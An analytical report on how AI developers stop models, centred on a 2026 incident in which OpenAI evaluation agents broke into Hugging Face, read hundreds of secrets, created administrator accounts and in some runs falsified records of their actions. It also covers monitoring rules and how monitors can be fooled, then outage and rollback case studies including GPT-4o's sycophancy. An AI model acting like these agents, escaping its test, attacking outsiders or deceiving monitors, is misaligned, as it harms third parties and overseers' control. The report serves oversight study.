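The restart looks like the worst decision of the episode, because by 7 July the evaluations were already paused and OpenAI only had to leave them that way. Stopping on 27 June would have meant interrupting work in progress. Neither report names the person who approved the restart or says whether that person knew what the on-call staff had found. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have".

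### A week in which nobody at OpenAI knew

The agents attacked Hugging Face for about three days without anyone at OpenAI noticing. The largest shutdown of agents in that period may have been accidental. METR found that a large share of the agents on the message board ended at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. By early that day, all 11 agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR doesn't know why, but it thinks an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a time when many of them would run out of budget together. OpenAI's report does not mention the simultaneous shutdown. If a person or program at OpenAI ended those runs, they did so a week before the company understood what the agents had been doing.

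Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems on 13 July, but the model kept running at OpenAI, and Hugging Face did not know whose model it was. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

### From the alert to the first stop

OpenAI's security tool raised another alarm at 12:03 Universal Time on 19 July, this time about unusual activity by accounts linked to the software library. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

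The alarm came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and the first stops came at 10:37. The 27 June alarm had come on a Saturday and the 5 July one on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend, so all three came at weekends, when a company depends most on whoever is on call. OpenAI does not blame staffing for any delay, and some responders may have been in other time zones.

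The agents gained much more access during those five and a half hours. At 14:43 they were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI does not report that they interfered with the tool. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders did not delete until 00:55 the next day. A model that is taking over the systems around it can become harder to stop the longer responders investigate, because it may take over systems they need to stop it.

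Stopping the activity took many separate actions. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and cut off the research environment's outbound network access.

The responders stopped the runs on evidence from inside OpenAI alone, before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. They discovered the link on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The responders on 27 June also had evidence of serious misbehaviour inside OpenAI, though less of it, and had let the run continue.

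### Ten days to stop every copy

Ending the ExploitGym runs did not shut down Internal Model 1, which researchers could still use for other work. Shutting down that model would not have ended the incident either, because some of the activity on 19 July came from a different unreleased model related to OpenAI's next generation, Astra, so OpenAI had to stop the models as well as the test.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Time since the 19 July alarm |
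|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began ending active ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, and the agents' network access | About a day |
| 23 July | All work using Internal Model 1's family, according to internal reports | 4 days |
| 25 July | All training and inference of Internal Model 1 and of models derived from it | 6 days |
| 29 July | One more checkpoint from the same family | 10 days |

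A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile, because if all work using the model's family had ended by the 23rd, nothing should have been left to stop on the 25th. OpenAI says the workloads "were reported shut down", so the first report may have been incomplete or left out the derived models. In either case, a report that a model has stopped is weaker evidence than checking whether it has.

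The checkpoint found on 29 July is better evidence of the problem. On 28 July, OpenAI updated its first public notice of the incident (OpenAI, 2026) to say that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day, its staff found another checkpoint from the same model family still in service. The statement may have been accurate, since it referred only to the model behind the breach. But by then OpenAI had spent more than a week on what it called a whole-of-company response, with help from outside experts, and still did not have a complete list of what was running.

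Suppose a company is running 41 copies of its AI models but has only 40 on its list. Any engineer with the right permissions can stop those 40 in a minute, but the last one keeps running, and giving another hundred engineers the same permissions won't stop it. To find it, the company needs an up-to-date inventory of every copy, showing where it runs and which model it came from.

Internal models are probably harder to track than public ones, which engineers can cut off by disabling a single name. Researchers save checkpoints throughout training, make new versions from them and run experiments under whatever labels they like. OpenAI described the checkpoint it had missed as "low-traffic", so it would barely have shown up in measures of how busy the machines were. A little-used copy can still do as much harm as any other once someone gives it a task.

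OpenAI also moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. When METR asked to run the model for its investigation, OpenAI replied that even its own researchers could not use it. Restarting the model would require someone with access to the restricted storage.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the incident the company also paused inference of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It suspended reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was able to stop its own research, and was willing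 to accept the delays once its leaders understood what had happened.

Neither OpenAI nor METR says how many people carried out any of these steps. OpenAI also doesn't name the people who ordered the stops, though it says that the teams involved reported regularly to executive leadership. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and talked to nine researchers in some depth, but their agreement with the company excluded its investigation and planned repairs, and they did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. The response timeline therefore relies on OpenAI's own account. METR's independent contributions are the approval to restart on 7 July, the unexplained mass stop of 12 July and the confirmation that outside investigators could not run the model.

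### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rules, small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For the most severe cases, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

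If both targets are met, the pause comes about an hour after the system flags the problem. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The more important change is that a run now stops unless somebody shows that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The responders that day could not have shown that the alarm was false, because their investigation had confirmed that the activity was real. If the system had ranked the alarm among the most severe, the new rule would have expected them to pause the run whether or not they found the activity worrying.

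News reports make the rule sound stricter than OpenAI's own documents do. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for an immediate pause, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alarm in time. In OpenAI's documents, paged responders "have the option to end the relevant experiments" and are "expected to pause" them. People still have to act, and the documents don't specify what happens if responders don't. But the wording suggests that responders can end an experiment without first asking an executive.

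OpenAI plans to close some of the remaining gaps. It is building a system that would stop an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond quickly. It is also developing tools to find and halt work across the company by the type of task, agent or evaluation, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do this in July. It is adding rules to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan on who can pause or end a run, isolate systems and approve a restart, but it has not published the names or job titles of those people. It also intends to revise its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

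The rule applies mainly to research. The monitoring is mandatory when OpenAI trains or evaluates any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Pausing a model that millions of people rely on is a much bigger decision than pausing a research experiment, and OpenAI didn't say in its August documents whether a paged engineer could make it.

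### What automation changes

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". No one would then be needed to stop a model, at least in the cases the software detects. Shutdown in those cases would not depend on someone being awake at five on a Sunday morning, or on a tired engineer being willing to interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment.

The people who matter most would then be those who maintain the monitor, because they decide which runs it covers and set the confidence threshold at which it acts. In July, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors already covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents. They did not run on the evaluations in which the breach began, so they could not have paged anyone, however many people were on call.

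OpenAI calculates that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had improved its monitoring during the investigation to recognise the behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor tuned on one incident may do worse on the next. The page would also have gone to staff who received a real alarm in June and let the run continue, so the rule about pausing is at least as important as the earlier warning.

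A monitor can also be fooled. Fortune cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in this way. During the breach, some agents worked on falsifying the record of their actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors read. The two organisations may be describing different records, but an automatic shutdown can fail if the records it uses have been falsified.

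OpenAI estimates that monitoring already adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and software that stops runs automatically will also sometimes stop a harmless one. Researchers who lose days of work this way will ask for a less sensitive setting. The people who control that setting could weaken the whole system without refusing to stop a model. A dishonest insider could do more damage by exempting one run from the monitor than by ignoring a page, since other people who received the page could still act on it. Automation reduces the need for staff to be awake and reachable, but it makes the company more dependent on the people who control the monitor, who are probably few. OpenAI has not disclosed how many there are or whether they need a second person's approval to change it.

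### Warnings from staff

The first warning in this case came from the team that saw the message board in late May, not from software. A faster paging system would not have helped them unless somebody acted on what they reported.

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and, under some pressure, promised rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour.

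*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents, which came out on 16 September. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks the public should hear about an incident, that employee can take the matter to senior leadership.

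An employee who saw today what the May team saw would have a formal way to report it, and the deadlines for telling the public would put pressure on someone to investigate. But even the shortest deadline is much longer than the three days the agents spent inside Hugging Face, and the procedure does not give the employee who reports the problem any power to pause the run.

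## Engineers locked out of their own systems: Facebook in 2021 and OpenAI in 2024

In the outages at Facebook on 4 October 2021 and OpenAI on 11 December 2024, nearly all the engineers with the authority and skill to make repairs lost access to the machines they needed to change at the same time. When Anthropic and OpenAI stopped models in the summer of 2026, their engineers could still log in and issue commands, as far as either company has reported.

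### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook runs its apps from large data centres. A private network, the backbone, links these to each other and to smaller sites that connect to the public internet. Engineers often take part of the backbone offline for maintenance. Facebook (2021) explains in its postmortem that during one such job, a command meant to check the backbone's available capacity disconnected the entire backbone instead. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug. Facebook did not publish the command or describe the bug, and when Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a company spokesman had nothing to add.

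The loss of the backbone automatically caused a second failure. Facebook's smaller sites hold its DNS servers, which turn a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a machine. Facebook had programmed these servers to stop announcing their location to the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres, since a site with a broken connection should not receive traffic. With the backbone gone, every site lost contact at once and all the servers stopped announcing their location, so other computers could not find them even though they were still working.

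The engineers' normal remote access ran over the networks that were down, and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate depended on DNS. Facebook also had out-of-band access, a separate way to reach equipment when the main network fails. This was down too, and Facebook does not explain why.

Engineers therefore had to go to the data centres. Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access, so it took extra time to activate the procedures for getting in and working on the machines. The engineers had also lost the tools they needed to diagnose the fault remotely, so they could not confirm what was wrong until they were on site.

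According to the NZ Herald, some employees' digital badges stopped working during the outage, security engineers could not get to server areas to assess the damage, and staff turned to Zoom and Discord because the internal messaging system was down. Facebook then sent a small team to its data centre in Santa Clara, California, to try a manual reset. Bisnow, a property news service, cites reports that the engineers with the skills for the reset were nowhere near Santa Clara. If so, Facebook could not make the repair until it brought together the people who could reach the machines and the people who knew how to fix them.

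The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by a reliability manager at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Facebook's postmortem doesn't give times for the individual steps or the number of people involved. The "small team" is the closest thing to a headcount, at a company with tens of thousands of employees.

Power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, so restarting everything at once could also have damaged electrical systems, and the surge in traffic could have caused new crashes. Facebook's engineers brought the load back gradually, drawing on regular "storm" drills in which the company deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. But no drill had simulated the loss of the whole backbone, so nobody had practised regaining access to the systems after such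 a failure.

### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI's outage began on a Wednesday afternoon, California time. The company runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed with a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has its own control plane and a data plane that does the work customers pay for, including inference. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), OpenAI's postmortem, describes the chain of failures.

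OpenAI had added a telemetry service to collect measurements from its control planes. Its configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the cluster's API servers, the part of the control plane that receives commands. The work needed to handle each request also grew with the size of the cluster. If it grew in proportion, a cluster ten times larger would put a hundred times the load on its API servers, because ten times as many machines would each send requests that took ten times as much work. The test cluster OpenAI had used the day before was evidently too small to show the problem.

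ChatGPT kept working at first despite the overload. OpenAI's services find one another through DNS, which in these clusters depends on the control plane, but each machine kept copies of recent DNS answers. While the copies expired over about 20 minutes, the services looked healthy and the rollout continued to more clusters. Once the copies were gone, services could no longer contact each other, and the surge of new lookups added to the load on the control planes.

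| Pacific time, 11 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 p.m. | OpenAI merges the change and automatic deployment starts |
| 2:51 p.m. | The change begins to reach the clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Customers notice the first minor effects; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 p.m. | The change has reached every cluster |
| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers start moving traffic away from affected clusters |
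| 3:40 p.m. | The disruption is at its worst |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | All clusters have recovered |

The engineers knew the cause three minutes after the first alert, while the change was still spreading. They only had to remove the telemetry service to fix it, but the command had to go through the API servers, which were too overloaded to process it. OpenAI calls this the "locked out effect". The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after the engineers identified the cause, and the last one recovered after four hours and 22 minutes.

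OpenAI's engineers tried three ways to regain access at the same time. They shrank the clusters so that fewer machines were sending requests, blocked network access to the administrative interface to keep new requests out while the servers caught up, and gave the API servers more computing power. Together, these steps eventually restored enough control to remove the telemetry service. OpenAI doesn't say which step worked best or how many people were involved. It doesn't mention sending anyone to a data centre, so the engineers probably still had working controls at a level below Kubernetes.

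OpenAI promised to build break-glass mechanisms so that engineers could reach the API servers "in any circumstances", and to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane. It would roll out infrastructure changes in stages and monitor the health of the clusters as well as the services on them. It also planned to test its systems by deliberately introducing faults, and to practise replacing an entire cluster quickly.

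### How one fault can disable both the service and its controls

An order to stop a model needs a network to carry it, a login system that accepts the sender, and a program at the other end with the capacity to process it. Engineers often build these on the same machines and networks as the service because it is cheaper and the company already maintains them. A fault in the shared part then disables both the service and the means of repairing or stopping it.

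A backup route helps only if it does not depend on the part that failed. Suppose a company has two ways of reaching its machines, and each is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of the first route's downtime comes from faults that also disable the second, both are down at least 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. Those hours are also likely to fall during a large incident, when the company most needs a way in.

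Companies do not always know that their backup depends on the system it backs up. Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, had an out-of-band network for managing its routers, but it turned out to depend on the main network, according to the Internet Society. When the main network failed in 2022, Rogers had to send engineers to the equipment. Microsoft had a milder version of the problem on 29 October 2025, when Azure Front Door, its service for directing web traffic, broke down. The portal that customers use to manage their Azure machines ran behind Front Door. Microsoft moved the portal off the service to let customers back in, according to a company notice copied in Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025).

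In the invented company described earlier, 200 engineers had permissions on the control plane. If they all log in through one system and it fails, none of them can act, and the same would be true of 2,000 engineers. Only people who can walk up to the machines, or who have an emergency route that is truly separate from that system, can still act. A company will usually keep both groups small, because an intruder could use the same routes.

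Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, has published more about such lockouts than either Facebook or OpenAI. It had two global outages in late 2025, for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November and about 25 minutes on 5 December. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's repair plan, says that in both outages the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with the products it sells, so an outage of those products can also lock out the people who repair them. In November, customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel couldn't change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare test to tell humans from bots and that test was down.

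Cloudflare later disclosed that before the repairs only "a handful of people" could use its break-glass routes, and that they could reach only some of the tools. This is one of the few public statements by a large internet company about how many people hold emergency access. If AI companies have similar arrangements, only a few people, perhaps five or so, might still have access when the normal controls fail.

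### When the service outlives its controls

Nobody ordered the Facebook and OpenAI outages, and customers lost the service before anyone could act, so these were not shutdowns in the sense used here. The danger is a fault that disables the controls but leaves the model running. An outage that also stops the model is bad for business, but it does not pose that danger.

Facebook came close to this only in a limited sense. Its machines still had power and engineers could not command them remotely, but most were nearly idle because no user requests were arriving. A model serving the public would have been nearly idle for the same reason. But agents working for a company's own staff inside one data centre, like those that escaped OpenAI's test in July 2026, could have carried on if the building's internal network still worked. Their developer's engineers would then have had to drive to the site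 to stop them.

OpenAI's 2024 outage is closer than Facebook's to the case of a model that keeps running while its engineers are locked out. Models in a cluster could keep serving customers for up to about 20 minutes while the cluster's control plane was overloaded, until the cached DNS records expired. By 3:27 p.m. engineers were moving traffic between clusters, so they still had some control over where customers' requests went and could probably have used it to cut the public off from a model. Stopping every copy from computing would have been much harder, because the usual command to do so goes through the control plane's API servers.

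Cloud providers have since had longer failures of this kind. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, disabled a database that many of its other systems in northern Virginia relied on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that virtual machines already running there stayed healthy. But the system that manages the physical servers could no longer renew its "leases" on them, and a server without a lease could not process changes to the state of its virtual machines. The leases expired gradually from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and AWS, which had no established procedure for this situation, didn't finish restoring them until 5:28 a.m. Many customers also couldn't sign in to the management console for the first hour and a half. AWS reports failed attempts to start machines but doesn't mention failed attempts to stop them, so we can only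 infer that a customer trying to switch off a model through AWS's controls that night might have failed. A customer already logged in to the machine itself could probably still have ended the program there.

A Microsoft failure on 8 December 2025 directly involved a frontier lab's models. An automated process replaced a security key that Azure's gateway for management commands was still using. For three hours and nine minutes, customers of Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for American public bodies, had trouble creating, changing or removing services. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) lists the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, among those affected. It reports only failures of management operations, so the models probably kept working. An agency might therefore have been unable to delete its copy of a model during those hours, even though it could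 still use it. Microsoft's own engineers were not locked out and began applying a fix after 34 minutes.

Two weeks later, Microsoft had trouble with a service that activates powerful permissions. Many companies don't let engineers hold such permissions all the time. Instead, an engineer is eligible for a role and switches it on when needed, sometimes with a colleague's approval. On 22 December, activations failed for some customers over more than ten hours, although retrying sometimes worked. During the failure, a list of eligible engineers would still have included some who couldn't use their access.

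On 2 February 2026, Azure customers in many regions had trouble managing their virtual machines for about six and a half hours. Microsoft listed "start, stop" among the failing operations in a notice posted during the outage, which is copied in Starburst's *Several Galaxy accounts are having issues to start clusters on Azure* (2026). Microsoft's later review mainly describes failures to deploy and enlarge groups of machines, so it's unclear how often attempts to stop a machine failed.

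These faults show that ordinary mistakes can cause the combination and that it can last for hours. No developer is known to have been trying to stop a model at the time, so none of the faults kept one running against its developer's wishes.

Making a system more reliable can also make it harder to shut down. After its 2024 outage, OpenAI wanted the data plane to survive for longer without the control plane, which is what its customers need. The same change would let a model go on answering for longer after engineers had lost control of it. Cloudflare now has its systems keep using the last good settings when they can't read new ones, and some of Microsoft's network gateways do the same when they lose contact with their controls. The keep-alive chips that Nitzberg proposed would instead stop working when they stopped receiving messages. With such chips, a fault like OpenAI's might have turned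 a few hours of disruption into a complete halt, so a company that cares about uptime has a strong reason not to want them. Break-glass access is a less disruptive compromise, because the model keeps running through the fault and somebody can still reach it, provided that the emergency route is really separate and enough people can use it.

### Whether the companies made the repairs

Facebook promised better testing and drills, including ways to simulate the loss of its backbone. It did not promise to loosen its physical security, arguing that better everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. Some evidence suggests that its preparation improved. According to @Scale, Meta's engineering conference series, the company avoided a major outage in March 2025 by using emergency tools to restart an entire region's control plane within minutes. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato,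 Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) credits a disaster recovery programme that dates back to Hurricane Sandy in 2012. That programme was already nine years old at the time of the 2021 outage, so its existence alone is little reassurance. The March 2025 recovery is better evidence, though the account comes from Meta's own engineers and concerns one region, not the whole network.

Cloudflare has the best-documented repairs. By spring 2026 it had built backup login routes for 18 key services and made the emergency tools available to more people. More than 200 of its engineering staff took part in a drill on 7 April. Less than five months earlier, only a handful of people could use the old routes. Cloudflare has not said how many people now have access.

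In December 2024, OpenAI promised break-glass (emergency) access to Kubernetes, but it does not appear to have announced that the work is finished. It had another long outage six months later. Late on 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update on its GPU servers removed the network routes from many of them. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI wrote that "the absence of break-glass tooling" to reconnect the servers had slowed recovery. Engineers had to reinstall the software on affected machines, and full service took more than 15 hours to return. The missing tool was different from the one OpenAI had promised, so the outage doesn't prove that it broke its word. But it suggests that the company had at most fixed the specific gap it knew about, without looking hard for similar ones. After the outage, OpenAI said it was planning regular disaster recovery drills.

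OpenAI's write-ups of several 2026 outages do not describe engineers losing all access. On 23 July, a provider's maintenance system mistakenly removed network routes, much as Facebook's had, but engineers could still move traffic to other regions, according to OpenAI (2026). In March, a faulty batch of automated changes took several models partly out of service, and OpenAI (2026) reports that engineers reassigned machines by hand and restored service in about 30 minutes.

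Other controls have worked less well. On 3 February 2026, engineers switched off a faulty feature at about 1:01 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) reports that most regions had recovered by 1:03 p.m. In one region, recovery took until 3:05 p.m. because users who kept retrying their logins had overloaded the systems that deliver new settings. If an order to switch off a model were sent the same way, it could reach most copies in two minutes and the last ones two hours later.

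On 30 September 2026, Microsoft had an overload similar to the one in 2024. Many delayed updates to network gateways started at once and overwhelmed the control plane that manages the gateways. Microsoft tried to add capacity, but problems in other services that the control plane depended on hindered this. Its engineers could still pause the updates and reverse an earlier change that had slowed the system, and they ended the disruption after five hours and 45 minutes. Microsoft expects to finish removing the obstacles to adding capacity in March 2027 and to have better protection against overload by June 2027.

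Even after engineers regain access, their changes may not stay in place. Early on 25 July 2026, OpenAI's engineers reversed a bad configuration and restored ChatGPT by 2:50 a.m. They had also tried to block the configuration from returning, but a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly. OpenAI (2026) reports that an automated process then reinstalled the configuration, and the errors returned at 4:24 a.m. The engineers had to repeat the repair and apply the correct block. If automation can restart a system that engineers have stopped, someone has to keep monitoring it after the first shutdown succeeds.

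## Withdrawing a bad change: Knight Capital in 2012, GPT-4o and Google Cloud in 2025

An engineer who can log in to a failing system still has to know what to switch off. Engineers apparently kept their access throughout three emergencies, and the outcome of each depended on how well someone had prepared a way to stop the failure. Knight Capital, a stockbroker, had no written plan for a runaway trading program in 2012 and lost more than $460 million on what the program did in about 45 minutes. In 2025, OpenAI could go back to an earlier version of GPT-4o but took about two days to decide to do so. Google had built an off switch for the part of its cloud that failed that June, and finished applying it within 40 minutes.

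A recent change caused the trouble in all three cases. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's reliability handbook, changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages. Withdrawing a bad change is therefore probably the kind of stop engineers know best, and a company that struggles with it is unlikely to do better with a full shutdown.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. One of its main programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what went wrong when Knight updated this program. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

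Knight updated the router so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which from then on would send orders indefinitely if switched on.

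Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, because Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to do so.

Between 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening 89 minutes later, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message that mentioned the router and the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

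When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones. These led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one of Knight's accounts at the opening but could not quickly tell where they were coming from. Their monitoring tool didn't raise alarms or display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

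Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, so it relied on its technology team to find the fault while the router kept trading. The update was the obvious suspect, and in one attempted repair the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. But those servers still had the old Power Peg code. Without the new code, the reused flag switched on the old code, and the seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

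Rolling back is usually the right response when a recent change has caused a fault, and Google tells its engineers to do it promptly if it is safe. At Knight it was unsafe because the previous version contained the fault, which nobody on the team seems to have known. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

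Without such guidance, an engineer who disconnected the router would have cut off customers at the start of the trading day on a guess, and would probably have had to answer for it if the guess was wrong. The team understandably kept looking for the fault. The SEC does not describe how Knight finally stopped the orders, how many people worked on the problem or who could have ordered a disconnection. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, the SEC (2013) announced.

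### GPT-4o, April 2025

An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode. OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives most of the dates.

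OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users started complaining right away, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI spent the next two days watching how people used the model and what they said about it, then decided on Sunday 27 April to withdraw the update.

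Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to tone down the behaviour. They began the rollback on Monday 28 April. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it was complete for free users and would "hopefully" be finished for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

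The rollback took around 24 hours. OpenAI's only explanation is that it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. ChatGPT had to keep answering during the switch, so engineers presumably loaded the old weights onto one group of machines at a time and moved users across as each group became ready. Removing a model without replacing it is simpler. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 in less than five hours, including the time it spent working out what the government's order required.

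OpenAI took longer to decide on the rollback than to carry it out, although it had been warned before the release. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had tried the new version, known inside the company as HH, and thought it felt off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. But in a small trial, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI trusted the trial and released the model.

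OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision. It acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with the employees' account, unless the discussion in the chat channel never reached the formal review. OpenAI's pre-release checks also included no test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither OpenAI nor the two reporters name the person who made the final decision to release it.

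The testers had the relevant knowledge but evidently could not hold back the release. OpenAI later promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the metrics looked good. That should give the testers' opinion more weight, but OpenAI did not say that any tester could stop a release alone.

On Sunday OpenAI decided to withdraw HH before it knew what had caused the problem. The teams that work on ChatGPT met on Monday to find the cause, and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to conversations that users liked. Knight's engineers had looked for the cause first, while the harm continued.

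Even so, the version that OpenAI restored, GG, released in late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI could have gone further back, but it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company that releases updates often may have to go back several versions to find a satisfactory one.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

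Programs that use Google's cloud send their requests through Service Control, which checks that each customer has permission and is within its quota. On 12 June 2025, it crashed in every region of the world. Ventrata, an affected customer, posted Google's full incident report as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On 29 May engineers had added a new type of quota check. They released it region by region, but the faulty code would run only when it met a particular kind of policy, and none existed yet, so the gradual release didn't test it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an update added such a policy with some fields left blank. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly wherever it ran.

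When the engineers added the check, they also built a "red button", a switch that could turn it off while leaving the rest of Service Control running. The engineers on duty were investigating within two minutes of the first crashes. Within ten minutes they had found the cause and started preparing the red button. It was ready at about 25 minutes, and they had applied it everywhere by 40.

Google already had a switch, but it needed about half an hour to use it after finding the fault. Half of that time went on getting the switch ready and the other half on reaching every region. Service took longer to return. According to Google's preliminary report, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), Google had the problem under control in every region except one by 12:48 p.m., more than 80 minutes after the switch had reached every region.

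The exception was Google's large region in Iowa, which took up to about two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Many copies of Service Control restarted there, all tried to read from the same database, and overloaded it. Service Control lacked the usual safeguard, randomised exponential backoff, in which a program that fails to get an answer waits for a random time before trying again, and waits longer after each failure.

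Suppose 10,000 programs restart together, and each needs to read once from a database that can handle 500 reads a second. If they all send their requests at once and retry every second, the database receives 20 times as many requests as it can handle, and many may time out before they are answered. If each program first waits a random time of up to a minute, the database receives about 167 requests a second and can answer them all. In Iowa, Google's engineers had to create this delay by hand, by limiting how quickly Service Control could restart. They also sent some of the traffic to other databases.

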